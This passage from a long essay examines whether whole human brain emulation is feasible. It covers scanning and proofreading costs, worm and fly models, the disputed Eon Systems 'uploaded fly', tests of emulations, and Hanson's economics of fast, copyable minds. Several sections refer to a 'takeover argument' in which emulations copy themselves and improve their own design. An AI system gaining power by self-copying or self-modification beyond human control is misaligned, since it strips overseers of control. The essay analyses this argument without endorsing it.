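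Researchers have mapped only samples of mammalian brains at synaptic resolution. Software found 523 million synapses in a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex and about 150 million in a human sample taken during surgery for epilepsy. *A multi-resolution imaging and analysis pipeline for comparative circuit reconstruction in insects* still puts the upper limit on volumes mapped at this resolution at about one cubic millimetre. Current mouse projects aim for ten cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 per cent of the brain.

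When Merkle wrote in 1989 that a map of a human-sized brain was a few decades away, the record was a map of 300 neurons. The record has since grown about 550-fold, to the male fly, and a human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons as the fly. If the record kept doubling at its average rate since 1986, about once every four and a half years, it would reach the human brain around 2110. This is a crude extrapolation from very few data points, and most of the progress is recent. The cost of the work is a better guide to whether progress will speed up.

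### The cost of correcting mistakes

Reconstructing each neuron of the first worm mapped cost an estimated $16,500 in today's money. Recent work on flies and zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. Mammalian neurons cost more because they are larger and branch more. Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*, estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron. Proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for one of the large cells in a mouse's cortex.

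In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated what it would take to map a whole mouse brain, which has roughly 70 million neurons. It expected 20 electron microscopes to run for about five years at a cost of $200 million to $300 million. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit company developing barcodes, adapted the estimate and added about $800 million for aligning the images and tracing the neurons. Proofreading added another $7 billion to $21 billion, at least about seven-eighths of the total. The whole project might take 17 years. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that proofreading would take around 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time.

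That is an average of about three hours per neuron, so the estimate already assumes that most mouse neurons take far less time than the 40-hour ones.

Proofreading has since become much cheaper, at least in tests. In 2025 Google researchers introduced PATHFINDER, which proposes ways to join fragments and rejects any result that doesn't look like a real cell, using a neural network trained on thousands of neurons that people had checked. On high-quality images it raised proofreading speed 84-fold, to about 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. At that rate, a whole mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take about 7.4 million hours of human work. This would cost $74 million instead of billions, at the $10 an hour that Zanichelli and colleagues give for outsourced proofreaders. That fits Schons's view that there is now a path to a mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million, though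 his path also relies on expansion and barcodes. Nobody has yet shown that PATHFINDER works as well across an entire brain.

Proofreaders may also be able to stop early. Martinez, Matelsky and colleagues (2026), in *Connectome quality converges predictably to reveal optimal stopping points during proofreading*, found that a network's overall properties stabilise predictably as proofreaders correct it, so a team can estimate its progress without knowing the correct final network. This helps scientists studying how a kind of brain is organised, but someone copying a particular brain has less reason to stop early, because the overall pattern can be right while many individual connections are wrong.

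### Scanning a human brain

A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, some 2,400 times that of a mouse. At 10 nanometres a side, that makes 1.2 × 10^21 voxels. The fastest electron microscopes split their beam into 91 and can record 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts. Stoppages and sample changes bring the sustained rate down to between 100 million and 200 million. At the higher figure:

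1.2 × 10^21 voxels ÷ 200 million voxels per second = 6 × 10^12 seconds ≈ 190,000 microscope-years

Nineteen thousand microscopes could therefore finish in ten years. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 30,000 microscopes over a decade, which implies a sustained rate nearer the bottom of the range. Only a handful of facilities worldwide now have several of these microscopes.

Even the lower rate is much faster than the imaging used for the best finished map. Each of the seven microscopes that scanned the male fly averaged less than a million voxels a second, and at that rate, imaging a human brain would take more than 100 million microscope-years. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a fly's fibres are finer than a mammal's and the team chose a slow method that produces very even images. But no one has finished a map of a mammal's brain at the faster rate, so the figure of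 190,000 depends on quick images being good enough to trace.

Expansion microscopy is slower at present. LICONN took six and a half hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, and at that rate a human brain would take 890,000 microscope-years. But its developers used an ordinary laboratory microscope, and the swollen tissue would suit faster ones. Light-sheet microscopes, which light up a thin plane of tissue and photograph it all at once, already record voxels about 56 times as fast, though not yet finely enough to trace every neuron. If engineers could combine that speed with LICONN's resolution, about 16,000 microscopes could scan a human brain in a year. Each extra round of staining to identify more proteins would require more time or more microscopes.

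The electron microscopes alone would cost between about $50 billion and $950 billion. That range assumes 190,000 microscope-years of imaging on machines that last four years, each costing $0.5 million to $10 million to buy and about as much again to maintain over three to five years. Proofreading at PATHFINDER's speed would take 18 billion hours, which would add about $180 billion at $10 an hour. Schons scales up from the cheaper methods he expects for mice and estimates about $100 billion for a first human connectome and tens of billions for each one after that, since the microscopes would already be paid for. To bring the price down to $1 billion, the cost per neuron would have to fall to about one cent.

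Storage looks easier. At two bytes per voxel, images of a mouse brain would fill about 1 exabyte (10^18 bytes), and images of a human brain 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes. The human images would take up more than a tenth of the world's digital storage in 2025, which one estimate put at 16,000 exabytes. But researchers have compressed such images 128-fold without making the neurons any harder to trace, which would bring a human brain down to around 20 exabytes. Large commercial data centres already hold several exabytes.

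Better AI will shorten some of these steps more than others. Proofreading is done on a computer, and many experts expect software to take over nearly all of it soon. Fixing, staining and imaging tissue depend on chemistry and on the number of microscopes, and Schons doubts that AI can speed them up as much. He guesses that the first human emulation will arrive in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, including the scan. He says it could easily cost ten times more and arrive 20 to 50 years later.

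High costs would delay the first emulation more than they would limit the number of later ones. The kind of takeover in this argument could begin with a single successful scan, because whoever held the file could copy it. The price makes a human scan unlikely soon but doesn't rule it out, because governments have funded projects costing tens of billions of dollars before.

The finished wiring diagram of a brain's synapses would take 2.7 petabytes to store, roughly a millionth of the size of the images it came from. Deleting the images would save a lot of money, but Zanichelli and colleagues advise keeping them in enough detail to show the structures inside cells. Nobody yet knows which of those structures a working emulation needs, and by the time anyone finds out, the brain would no longer exist to be scanned again.

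## Turning a brain map into a working mind

A connectome loaded into a computer would do nothing by itself. A simulation also requires data on how each neuron responds to the signals it receives, how strongly each synapse passes them on, and how both change with use. Researchers have to measure these properties in living tissue or infer them from the shapes of the neurons and synapses in the map.

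### What the map leaves out

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the brain's timescales span at least twelve orders of magnitude, from pulses that last milliseconds to physical changes over decades. Researchers understand the fast processes much better than the slow ones.

| Process | Timescale | What a connectome shows | How well researchers understand it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron's response to input | milliseconds | the cell's shape, but not its channels | well, for cells they have recorded |
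| Transmission at a synapse | milliseconds | position, size, often the transmitter | fairly well |
| Short-term plasticity | milliseconds to seconds | almost nothing | simple models fit the data |
| Neuromodulation | seconds to hours | little about which chemicals act where | poorly |
| Long-term plasticity | minutes to days | the results of past learning | several rules, all incomplete |
| Growth and loss of connections | days to weeks | a single moment | very poorly |

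Whether a neuron fires depends on the channels in its membrane and how they are spread over its branches. To study them, researchers use patch clamping, in which they seal a fine glass pipette against a living cell, inject current and record the voltage. Software then adjusts a model neuron until it responds as the real one did. The method works well, one cell at a time, but different combinations of channels can produce nearly identical recordings. A model can therefore match every measurement and still respond wrongly to an untested input.

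A synapse's strength is partly visible. Holler and colleagues showed in 2021 that in one area of mouse cortex, a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength. But strength also changes from moment to moment. In a common model, each synapse has a limited supply of transmitter, which is used up by pulses and recovers with rest. If each pulse uses half of what remains, a second pulse straight after the first has half the effect of the first, and a third has a quarter.

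Neuromodulators are chemicals that change how neurons respond, often many neurons at once and at some distance from the cell that released them. The worm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons but makes more than 300 neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that carry out much of this modulation. In 2023 Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and recorded the responses of other neurons, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently from what the wiring predicted, because some pass outside the synapses. As of 2025, no simulation of the worm included neuropeptides. In mice, researchers have found between 500 and 850 peptides, about half of them classical neuropeptides, but have sensors for only a few.

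The best-known rule for long-term learning depends on timing. A synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakens if it fires after. This rule fails to reproduce the effects of firing rate and of bursts, so modellers have added terms for groups of pulses or for the calcium that flows into the cell. It is hard to tell which version is right because the changes unfold over hours or days, through chains of molecular reactions that researchers cannot easily follow in living tissue. A connectome does not reveal the rule either, although it contains the results of a lifetime's learning.

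A brain also needs something to sense and something to move. Losing sensation or movement impairs real brains, so an emulation without sensory input would probably not stay normal for long. Researchers disagree about whether it would need a copy of the original person's body. Some point out that a person's motor skills are tuned to the length and weight of their limbs, and that hormones shape temperament and drives. Others reply that people who lose limbs or hear through cochlear implants are still themselves, so a generic body would do if the emulation could adapt to it. But adapting requires plasticity, which is one of the processes researchers understand least.

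### Why the argument needs learning

A model with fixed synapses would start with what the person knew on the day of the scan. It could probably hold a conversation, since following a sentence depends more on ongoing neural activity than on lasting changes to synapses. It could also use old skills, but like a patient with severe amnesia, it couldn't retain anything new except by writing it down. That might be enough for routine work, because whoever ran the model could reload the same saved state every morning.

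An emulation that cannot learn as the person did would be poorly suited to research, which usually takes months of absorbing results and revising ideas. It would be even less suited to mastering and improving its own design. The takeover argument's third premise is that the emulation does learn this way, and the part of the fourth premise about emulations improving themselves depends on it.

Slightly wrong learning rules would cause a different problem, because their errors could compound. Suppose a model strengthened the synapses it used by 1 per cent too much each day, and nothing corrected the error. After a month those synapses would be 35 per cent too strong, and after a year they would be 38 times as strong as they should be. An emulation running at a hundred times human speed would reach that point in under four days. Real brains have mechanisms that hold such growth in check, but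 a modeller would have to get those right as well.

A large error would probably ruin the emulation, since most arbitrary changes to a working brain make it worse at everything. Small errors are more worrying for anyone who hopes uploads will stay like the people they came from, because the emulation might keep working well while its temperament, habits and aims drifted away from the original's. A test on its first day would not reveal this drift.

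### Forty years with the worm's wiring

Researchers have had the worm's connectome since 1986, but nobody has built a faithful emulation of the worm. An ordinary consumer machine can run a model of 300 neurons, so a lack of computing power isn't the reason.

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began around 2011, built a simulated worm that crawls. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass from the nervous system to the body but not back. BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, sends signals both ways. Its 136 detailed neurons, a little under half the real number, control a simulated body with 96 muscles that zigzags towards an attractive chemical. The team checked five of those neurons against patch-clamp recordings. For the synapses, it used software to search for settings that made the whole network's activity resemble recordings from real worms.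 The worm was the first animal to have its wiring mapped, yet this model still relies on fitted values for most of what the map leaves out.

Another approach is to model neural activity without using the wiring. Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the neurons would do next. The predictions held for up to about 20 seconds. The researchers estimated from how much more data helped that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

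The worm is harder to model than its size suggests. Most of its neurons signal through gradual changes in voltage rather than pulses. Its body bends constantly, which makes cells hard to track under a microscope. Even worms of the same sex and age can differ in 40 to 50 per cent of their synaptic connections. Researchers could not control the worm's neurons with light until 2005, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation of any kind. The long delay is therefore partly due to poor tools and few researchers. But if wiring had been enough, a small group with a cheap computer could have built a working model decades ago.

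### Two models of the fly

Two 2024 studies of the fruit fly give more reason for optimism. Philip Shiu and colleagues modelled nearly the whole brain, with over 127,400 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. They used the same simple integrate-and-fire equations for every neuron. The number of synapses between two cells determined the strength of their connection, and the predicted transmitter determined whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. The only number left to fit was how much one synapse affects the voltage of its target. The team chose it so that activating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons made a particular feeding neuron fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

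The researchers then activated or silenced other neurons in the model and compared the results with those from living flies. The model was right in 91 per cent of 164 predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming. This is strong evidence that wiring reveals a great deal about function, at least for short pathways from a sensation to a response. But the model's neurons are silent until something stimulates them, whereas a real brain is always active. The model also has no gap junctions, treats dopamine as just another excitatory signal, and cannot learn.

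Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled about 45,000 neurons of the fly's visual system. They took the connections from electron microscopy and set the missing numbers, such as how quickly each type of cell responds, by training the model to detect the direction and speed of motion in film clips. After training, the model's cells responded much like those that experimenters had measured in real flies, although the team had not trained them to. Performance fell sharply when the team scrambled the wiring or the signs of the synapses. Combining the wiring with a plausible task recovered some of what the map omits. This may be harder to repeat for parts of the brain whose tasks are less well defined.

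### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly walking towards banana slices, stopping to clean its antennae, and eating. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company claimed that the emulation was complete, with over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses.

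The company explained the construction in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). It had joined Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of the fly's body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds the two exchange signals:

1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons. Sugar on the legs triggers taste neurons, and virtual dust triggers touch neurons in the antennae.
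2. The brain model calculates which other neurons fire in response.
3. The program reads a few of the neurons that carry commands out of the brain, including two for steering and one for forward speed.
4. Controllers in the body model turn those readings into movement, which changes what the fly senses next.

Researchers had already trained the controllers to walk by imitating real flies. Eon's staff set by hand how strongly each command neuron would affect the body. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons descending from its brain, and a nerve cord that turns their signals into leg movements. The demonstration used a handful of these neurons and left out the cord. It also included Lappalainen's visual model, but Eon Systems called the model's activity somewhat "decorative" because it had little effect on what the simulated fly did. The company added that plasticity, learning and hormonal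 changes were largely missing.

Critics objected mainly to the word "uploaded". Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a body model with built-in walking can turn almost any signal into fly-like behaviour, so the video hides the brain model's errors. The virtual world may also have been so simple that only one action made sense at each moment. If so, a short list of rules could have worked as well: groom when dusty, eat when touching sugar, otherwise walk.

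Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who has long advocated preserving brains for future uploading, called the video misleading. He said the field most lacks a catalogue of the electrical and molecular behaviour of each type of neuron and synapse. Srinivas Turaga, who worked on the visual model, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly (*‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*).

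Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, conceded to the same outlet that the result was not "a full blown copy of a fly" and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. He co-wrote Zanichelli's report and owns shares in Eon, so the report's favourable account of his 2024 model is not independent. Andregg has defended the original term by saying uploading comes in degrees. But by that standard Shiu's model was already a partial upload in 2024, before it had a body, and people could no longer tell from the word how close the field is to copying an animal.

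### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Turaga was commenting on a new experiment that lends his suspicion some support. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) attached a model of the worm's nervous system to a simulated fly and trained the combination to walk. They fed a random mixture of readings from 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. An artificial neural network learned to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at the fly's leg joints. It was trained by deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that rewarded it for imitating recordings of real flies. The connections within the worm model stayed fixed.

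The simulated fly walked very realistically, with the right joint angles and coordination between its six legs. Yet the model used the wiring of a worm, which has no legs, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs alone than a worm has neurons in total. Brunton and colleagues conclude that we can learn nothing about either animal from the model, and that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's wiring, since all the learning took place in the part that drove the legs.

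They had not tested that last claim when the journal *eLife* published the paper with its reviews in August 2026. One reviewer asked them to repeat the experiment with shuffled or random connections. Another pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so the network might have been using a real rhythm from the worm. The researchers attribute the rhythm in the worm's neurons to signals coming back from the stepping legs, which gives some reason to doubt the second reviewer's explanation, but only the experiment with shuffled or random connections could settle it.

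The result doesn't discredit every model based on a connectome. Shiu's 2024 tests compared particular neurons with their counterparts in living flies, without using a trained network to get from the prediction to the measurement. The sphinx shows that lifelike behaviour isn't evidence for a brain model when some other component could have produced it. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a simulated fly that walks and flies under the control of a network trained only to mimic real flies. The same mistake would be easy to make with a model of a human brain. Someone could attach a crude one to a language model and get fluent conversation that came almost entirely from the language model.

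### How to test a copy

One way to avoid that mistake is to check the neurons themselves. ZAPBench, a benchmark built on recordings of more than 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish, gives a model ten seconds of activity and scores its prediction of the next thirty. The recordings capture about one image a second, which is far too slow to show individual pulses. Thirty seconds is also too short to test whether a model learns correctly, because the 1 per cent daily error described above would change a synapse by only about three parts in a million in that time.

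Anthony Zador and colleagues proposed a behavioural test in 2023. A virtual animal passes if nobody can distinguish it from a real one as it explores new places, responds to threats and learns new tasks. The sphinx is a reason for caution here too, but the new places and tasks make this test harder to pass by imitation. There is no particular reason to expect a network trained to imitate walking to cope with a situation it has never met.

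Interventions are probably the most informative test of an emulation. If silencing a neuron stops a living fly from feeding, silencing its counterpart should stop the emulated fly from feeding too. A component trained on normal behaviour would be unlikely to get this right by luck. Carboncopies Foundation also wants to know whether an emulated fly has the same internal compass as a real one and the memories of the individual it came from.

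Memory could provide a good test in animals. Experimenters could teach a fly to avoid an odour, scan its brain, and see whether the emulation avoids it too. Testing how the emulation learns afterwards is harder because the scan kills the original, so nobody can give both the same experiences and compare them a month later. Experimenters could only compare the emulation with other animals of its kind. Comparing a copy of a person with other people would show whether it learns like a human being, but not whether it is changing as that person would have.

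### Learning function from structure

Many researchers think they can fill the gaps without measuring every cell. They would record from a small living animal's neurons, activate or silence them one by one, and then map the same animal's brain with its important proteins labelled. With enough examples, software could learn to predict how a neuron or synapse behaves from its shape and molecules. Researchers would then use the software on maps of larger brains, where recording everything is not feasible.

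Holler's finding about the size of synapses is a small part of such a translation, and the two fly models suggest that wiring narrows the possibilities considerably. Wiring may also reduce the experiments needed. Only about 0.01 per cent of the possible pairs of neurons in a fly's brain share a synapse, so Pospisil and colleagues argue that experimenters could ignore the rest and measure about one ten-thousandth as many interactions. This assumes that neurons without a synapse between them have little direct effect on each other. Randi found that signals in the worm often bypass synapses, so it is risky to rely too heavily on that assumption.

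The evidence on whether training a model on some brains helps it predict activity in another is mixed. Wang and colleagues trained a network on recordings from the visual cortex of several mice, kept its shared core fixed, and found that it predicted each mouse's neurons better than networks trained on that mouse alone. In zebrafish, training a model first on two other fish did not improve its predictions for a third. Zanichelli and colleagues think that single failure is weak evidence about whether the approach can eventually work. But both cases involve animals of the same species, and the plan requires transfer between much less similar brains.

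Results from the worm may transfer badly because most of its neurons don't fire pulses. Zebrafish are vertebrates, but researchers usually record from larvae less than a week old, which have limited memory. Mice are closer to humans, and researchers have already recorded about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex and mapped a cubic millimetre of the same tissue. Scattered light keeps them from recording all 70 million neurons in the mouse's brain. In humans, surgeons sometimes remove living tissue that researchers can patch-clamp, and one of the best probes used during surgery has recorded about 100 neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that complete single-cell recordings of a human brain will probably never be possible.

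The plan is weakest on learning. It needs large amounts of data on brain structure and function together, and such data barely exist for plasticity, the way experience changes the brain. In every animal that Zanichelli and colleagues review, the longest recordings of neural activity cover at most about a hundredth of the animal's life. Software trained on them might learn how a synapse behaves at a given moment but very little about how a month of experience would change it. A first human emulation built this way could plausibly talk and reason long before it could learn as the person it was copied from did.

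### When emulation might work

Experts' dates for human emulation differ by decades or more, mainly because they make different assumptions about this step. Kurzweil's 2005 forecast of human-level artificial intelligence by 2030 relied on brain emulation, but with four years left, nobody has faithfully emulated a worm. Bostrom estimated roughly mid-century in 2014, and Schons estimated the late 2040s in 2026, but Schons's slow case, which allows for delays, extends almost to 2100.

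Hayworth was much less hopeful in March 2026. He put a true upload of a fly years to decades away, and a human upload many decades, perhaps centuries, away. His estimate assumes that experimenters will need many years of laboratory work to build the catalogue of neurons and synapses. His timetable would shorten considerably if software could infer most of that catalogue from labelled maps. Otherwise, Schons's central date looks very early.

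The clearest timelines for the mouse are for mapping its brain. Hayworth thinks a complete connectome is probably a decade or more away, at least twice as long as Schons's path would take. Even on Schons's schedule, a faithful mouse emulation could hardly arrive before the early 2030s, and researchers would still have to turn the finished map into a running emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a comprehensive mouse programme would cost between $100 million and about $1 billion, and think a working mouse emulation would probably set off massive investment in human emulation.

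## Thinking faster and making copies

An emulation no smarter than the person it came from could still get far more done. Whoever ran it could move it to faster hardware, copy it onto as many computers as they could afford, and restart it from a saved state whenever it got tired. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) lists all of these among the advantages that software minds would have over people.

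### What a speed-up is worth

The speed-up factor is the number of seconds of thinking an emulation does in one second of clock time.

| Speed-up | Thinking done in one minute | In an eight-hour night | In one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 minutes | 40 hours | 5 years |
| 10 | 10 minutes | 80 hours | 10 years |
| 1,000 | almost 17 hours | 11 months | 1,000 years |
| 1,000,000 | 1.9 years | about 900 years | 1 million years |

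An emulation running five times faster than a human could do a full week's work while its supervisor slept. Managers already cope with something similar when they return from a week's holiday. An emulation running 1,000 times faster would have almost 17 hours to do other work while its supervisor spent one minute reading a progress report. Even a small advantage adds up if it lasts. Sotala points out that a mind running 10 per cent faster than its rivals gains more than a month every year.

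Thinking faster doesn't make the rest of the world faster. Suppose a research project takes a year, half of it spent thinking and half waiting for experiments. At a speed-up of 1,000, an emulation would finish the thinking in under five hours, but the project would still take six months. In general, if a fraction f of the work speeds up by a factor of n, the whole project speeds up by:

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/n)

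Under Amdahl's law, the part of a task that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole task can be done. Sotala uses the law to explain why adding processors might make a mind only modestly faster, but it also applies to projects. If unavoidable waiting took up 1 per cent of a year-long project, emulations could finish it at most 100 times faster. They would therefore pull ahead of humans most easily in mathematics, software or law, and least easily in work such as testing drugs on patients.

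Hanson expected in 1994 that the first uploads would gain little from running very fast. People learn most of a job by watching and working with colleagues, and at first nearly all of an upload's colleagues would be human. Factories and offices would also run at a human pace. Extra speed would become worth paying for once enough of an upload's colleagues were also uploads running at the same speed.

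### Copying a trained expert

Sotala notes that a human child takes nine months to gestate and then usually two to three decades to become productive. An emulation's knowledge and skills would be stored in a file. If a model that can learn needs about 5 petabytes, roughly twice the earlier figure for one that cannot, the file could be sent in about seven hours over a connection like that of a single LineShine node, which Feng and colleagues put at 1.6 terabits a second. The copy could start work immediately with everything the original knew.

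In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson suggested that employers would train a few machine minds intensively and copy only the best. But a thousand copies of one heart surgeon would know only what that surgeon knows, and would probably make the same mistakes. Hanson had acknowledged in 1994 that this lack of variety would be a handicap in creative work, but he thought it could be an advantage in a field like contract law, where clients might value a large supply of standardised workers with a shared reputation.

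Saved states would also let emulations work without a break. Sotala describes a proposal by the researcher Carl Shulman to save an emulation while it is rested and motivated, delete it when it tires, and start again from the saved version. The restarted emulation would remember nothing that happened after the save, so, like an emulation that cannot learn, it would suit routine work better than research.

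Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) builds much of an imagined economy on this idea. His "spurs" are copies that start at the beginning of a working day and end or retire by its close. He estimates that they would cost a third to a half as much as ordinary emulations, though whatever they learned would be lost. He expects spurs to do most of the work, often in tasks that take about an hour as they experience it.

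Anyone who wanted to keep a mind running fast for long might also need saved copies. Hanson thinks minds become inflexible with experience and could no longer compete with younger ones after a few centuries of their own time. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would live through 300 years in less than four months. Its owner would then need to retrain an earlier copy.

An emulation could also run slowly instead of stopping. In AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, Hanson's middle estimate for the slowest useful speed is one ten-billionth of human speed. An emulation running at that speed since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year. Slowing down further would save little, because someone would still have to pay for the memory that holds the mind.

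### Wages in an economy of copies

In a 1994 essay, Hanson uses the example of an uploaded contract lawyer to explain how copying could push down wages. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She has no strong feelings about having copies, so she agrees if the copy would earn enough to make its life worth living. The copy could even take out a loan to buy its own hardware and repay it from its wages.

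As long as contract lawyers earn more than the minimum an uploaded lawyer would accept, it is profitable to make another copy of her. Wages therefore keep falling until they are close to that minimum. This would happen even if most uploads refused to be copied, because a few willing ones could supply the whole market. A large share of all contract lawyers would then be copies of one person. Hanson thought that if early uploads had a big enough head start, billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every kind of job. In *The Age of Em* he expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person.

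The cost of running a copy sets a floor under wages. Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for a job would fall to the rent on the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it took to get two productive emulations to compete for the job. If training cost $10 million and employers made a million copies, each copy would have to earn back only $10. Hanson expects almost all wages to be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and its utilities once emulations of 1,000 people are competing for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds.

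If that cost fell below what a person needs for food and housing, most people could not live on what they earned. The research group Epoch AI similarly argues that human-level AI in general could lower wages in the short run if digital workers multiply faster than the buildings and equipment they use, though better technology might offset this. The group considers it highly plausible that limited land and energy would push human wages below subsistence in the long run. Hanson expects people who own shares or land to grow richer anyway, because total wealth would rise very fast.

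### How fast the economy might grow

Hanson has estimated that growth rate in several ways, and his 2008 article extrapolates from past growth. The human population doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering, and about every 900 years once they farmed. The world economy now doubles about every 15 years. The switch to farming made growth roughly 250 times faster, and the switch to industry made it 60 times faster. Hanson concludes that a similar jump would bring the doubling time down to between a week and a month. But his own figures give a slower range, from about three weeks (15 years divided by 250) to three months (15 years divided by 60). Two past transitions are also very little evidence that a third will happen, or of how large it would be.

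Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, instead uses a standard economic model in which output Y depends on technology A, labour L, ordinary computers M, and all other capital K:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

The exponents show how much each input matters. Hanson sets α at 0.25, so 1 per cent more labour produces about 0.25 per cent more output. He sets β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. Until machines can do human work, labour grows only as fast as the human population, and the model gives annual growth of 4.3 per cent. Once they can, people can buy labour in the same way as computers, and the growth rate becomes:

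(a + (α + γ) × p) ÷ (1 − α − β − γ)

Here a is the growth rate of general technology, 1 per cent a year, and p is the rate at which computers get cheaper. If their price halves every two years, p is about 35 per cent, and the economy would grow by 45 per cent a year, doubling every 18 months and growing about 90-fold in a decade. Raising the three exponents by a fifth, with a small adjustment to technology, cuts the doubling time to less than six months. Reserving some jobs for humans lengthens it to 27 months.

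Nearly all the acceleration in this model comes from the falling price of computers. If the price halves every four years, the economy takes almost three years to double. If the price stops falling, growth is 4.3 per cent, the same as without machine workers. Hanson calls his assumptions conservative because they hold the rate of technological improvement fixed, whereas faster production might raise it. But the model also assumes that new machines are ready as soon as someone pays for them and never wear out.

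*The Age of Em* again estimates that the economy would double every few weeks. Hanson bases this partly on the historical trend and partly on how long today's factories would take to produce their own mass in goods. He says that how fast the emulations think should add little to growth. He gives more weight to factories being able to make workers as quickly as they make machines, so the economy would not run short of workers to use the machines.

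The economist Bryan Caplan replied in Econlib (2016) that political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks would keep the world economy from ever doubling in a year, let alone in a month. In a comment under the article, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked which part of the infrastructure no amount of technology could double in a year, and pointed to molecular nanotechnology (manufacturing with molecule-sized machines). Caplan didn't name a specific bottleneck in the article, but Yudkowsky relied on a technology that nobody has built. Chip factories are an obvious candidate for a bottleneck with existing technology, since they take years to build and emulations could not multiply without chips. That makes a doubling time of weeks hard to believe, but it is a weaker objection to a doubling time of several years.

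### Where the million-fold speed-up comes from

Hanson expects most emulations to run about 1,000 times as fast as people, with much higher speeds possible. Claims like this usually start from the fact that a chip switches billions of times a second, while a neuron fires at most a few hundred times.

*Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, estimates how much faster than a brain an emulation could run. A neuron usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest electronic circuits switch in about 1.5 trillionths of a second. If a program needed only the time of 10,000 switches, or 15 billionths of a second, to calculate whether a neuron fires, the emulation would run about a million times as fast as a brain. Signal delays would not prevent this in a machine the size of a brain, because signals travel along nerve fibres at 0.5 to 120 metres a second and through circuit boards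 at about half the speed of light, which is at least a million times faster. Hanson adds that the cost of energy and cooling could keep speeds lower.

This estimate allows for one calculation every 20 milliseconds. The brain models described earlier update each neuron 200 times in that period, once every 0.1 milliseconds, and each update depends on the one before. At a speed-up of N, the computer has 100/N microseconds for each update. At a million, that is a tenth of a billionth of a second, which is less than one cycle of a processor running at three billion cycles a second. A million-fold speed-up therefore needs radically different hardware or a much simpler description of the neuron that still produces the right behaviour.

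The limit is much lower on the chips in today's data centres. Suppose 20,000 H100s run one emulation, a number that depends mainly on memory, as explained below. Each chip then handles 4.3 million neurons. Updating a five-compartment neuron takes about 350 operations, so each chip must do 1.5 billion operations per step. At reduced precision, an H100 performs about 130 trillion operations a second, so updating the neurons alone takes about 11 microseconds. A speed-up of 5 allows 20 microseconds per step, which leaves some time for synapses and for communication between chips. A speed-up of 10 allows only 10 microseconds, which is too short even for the neuron updates.

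Adding chips would raise this limit, because each would have fewer neurons to update. With ten times as many chips, updating the neurons would take just over one microsecond. This supports Hanson's view that the cost of running an emulation would rise roughly in proportion to its speed, at least until communication between chips became the bottleneck. At 100 times human speed, each step would last one microsecond, but Feng and colleagues measured 1.07 microseconds for a signal to make a single hop across LineShine's network. Such a machine therefore couldn't reach that speed if every chip had to receive signals from the others before each step.

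But most pulses don't have to arrive by the next step. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (Wang, Theilman and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of the fruit fly's brain in which every pulse takes 1.8 milliseconds to reach its target. One version of the software could therefore run ten steps, or one millisecond of brain time, between exchanges of signals. If an emulation's chips exchanged signals that often, a network with a delay of one microsecond would allow a speed-up of nearly 1,000. However, the shortest delay in Feng and colleagues' human-scale model is a single step, and neurons joined by connections that fast would have to share a chip.

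A large machine could not run much faster than that. The fastest nerve fibres carry a signal the length of a human brain in about 1.4 milliseconds. At half the speed of light, a signal takes about 0.67 microseconds to cross a hall 100 metres long, which is only about 2,100 times faster. Engineers would have to make the machine smaller to run it faster without delaying signals.

### What purpose-built chips could change

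Wang and colleagues, at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, tested the fly model on Intel's Loihi 2, a chip designed to run networks of neurons that fire pulses. The chip keeps memory beside the circuits that do the calculations, which avoids much of the data movement that slows ordinary processors. The whole fly model fitted on 12 chips and ran about 3 to 350 times faster than a conventional simulation, with the largest speedups when few neurons were firing.

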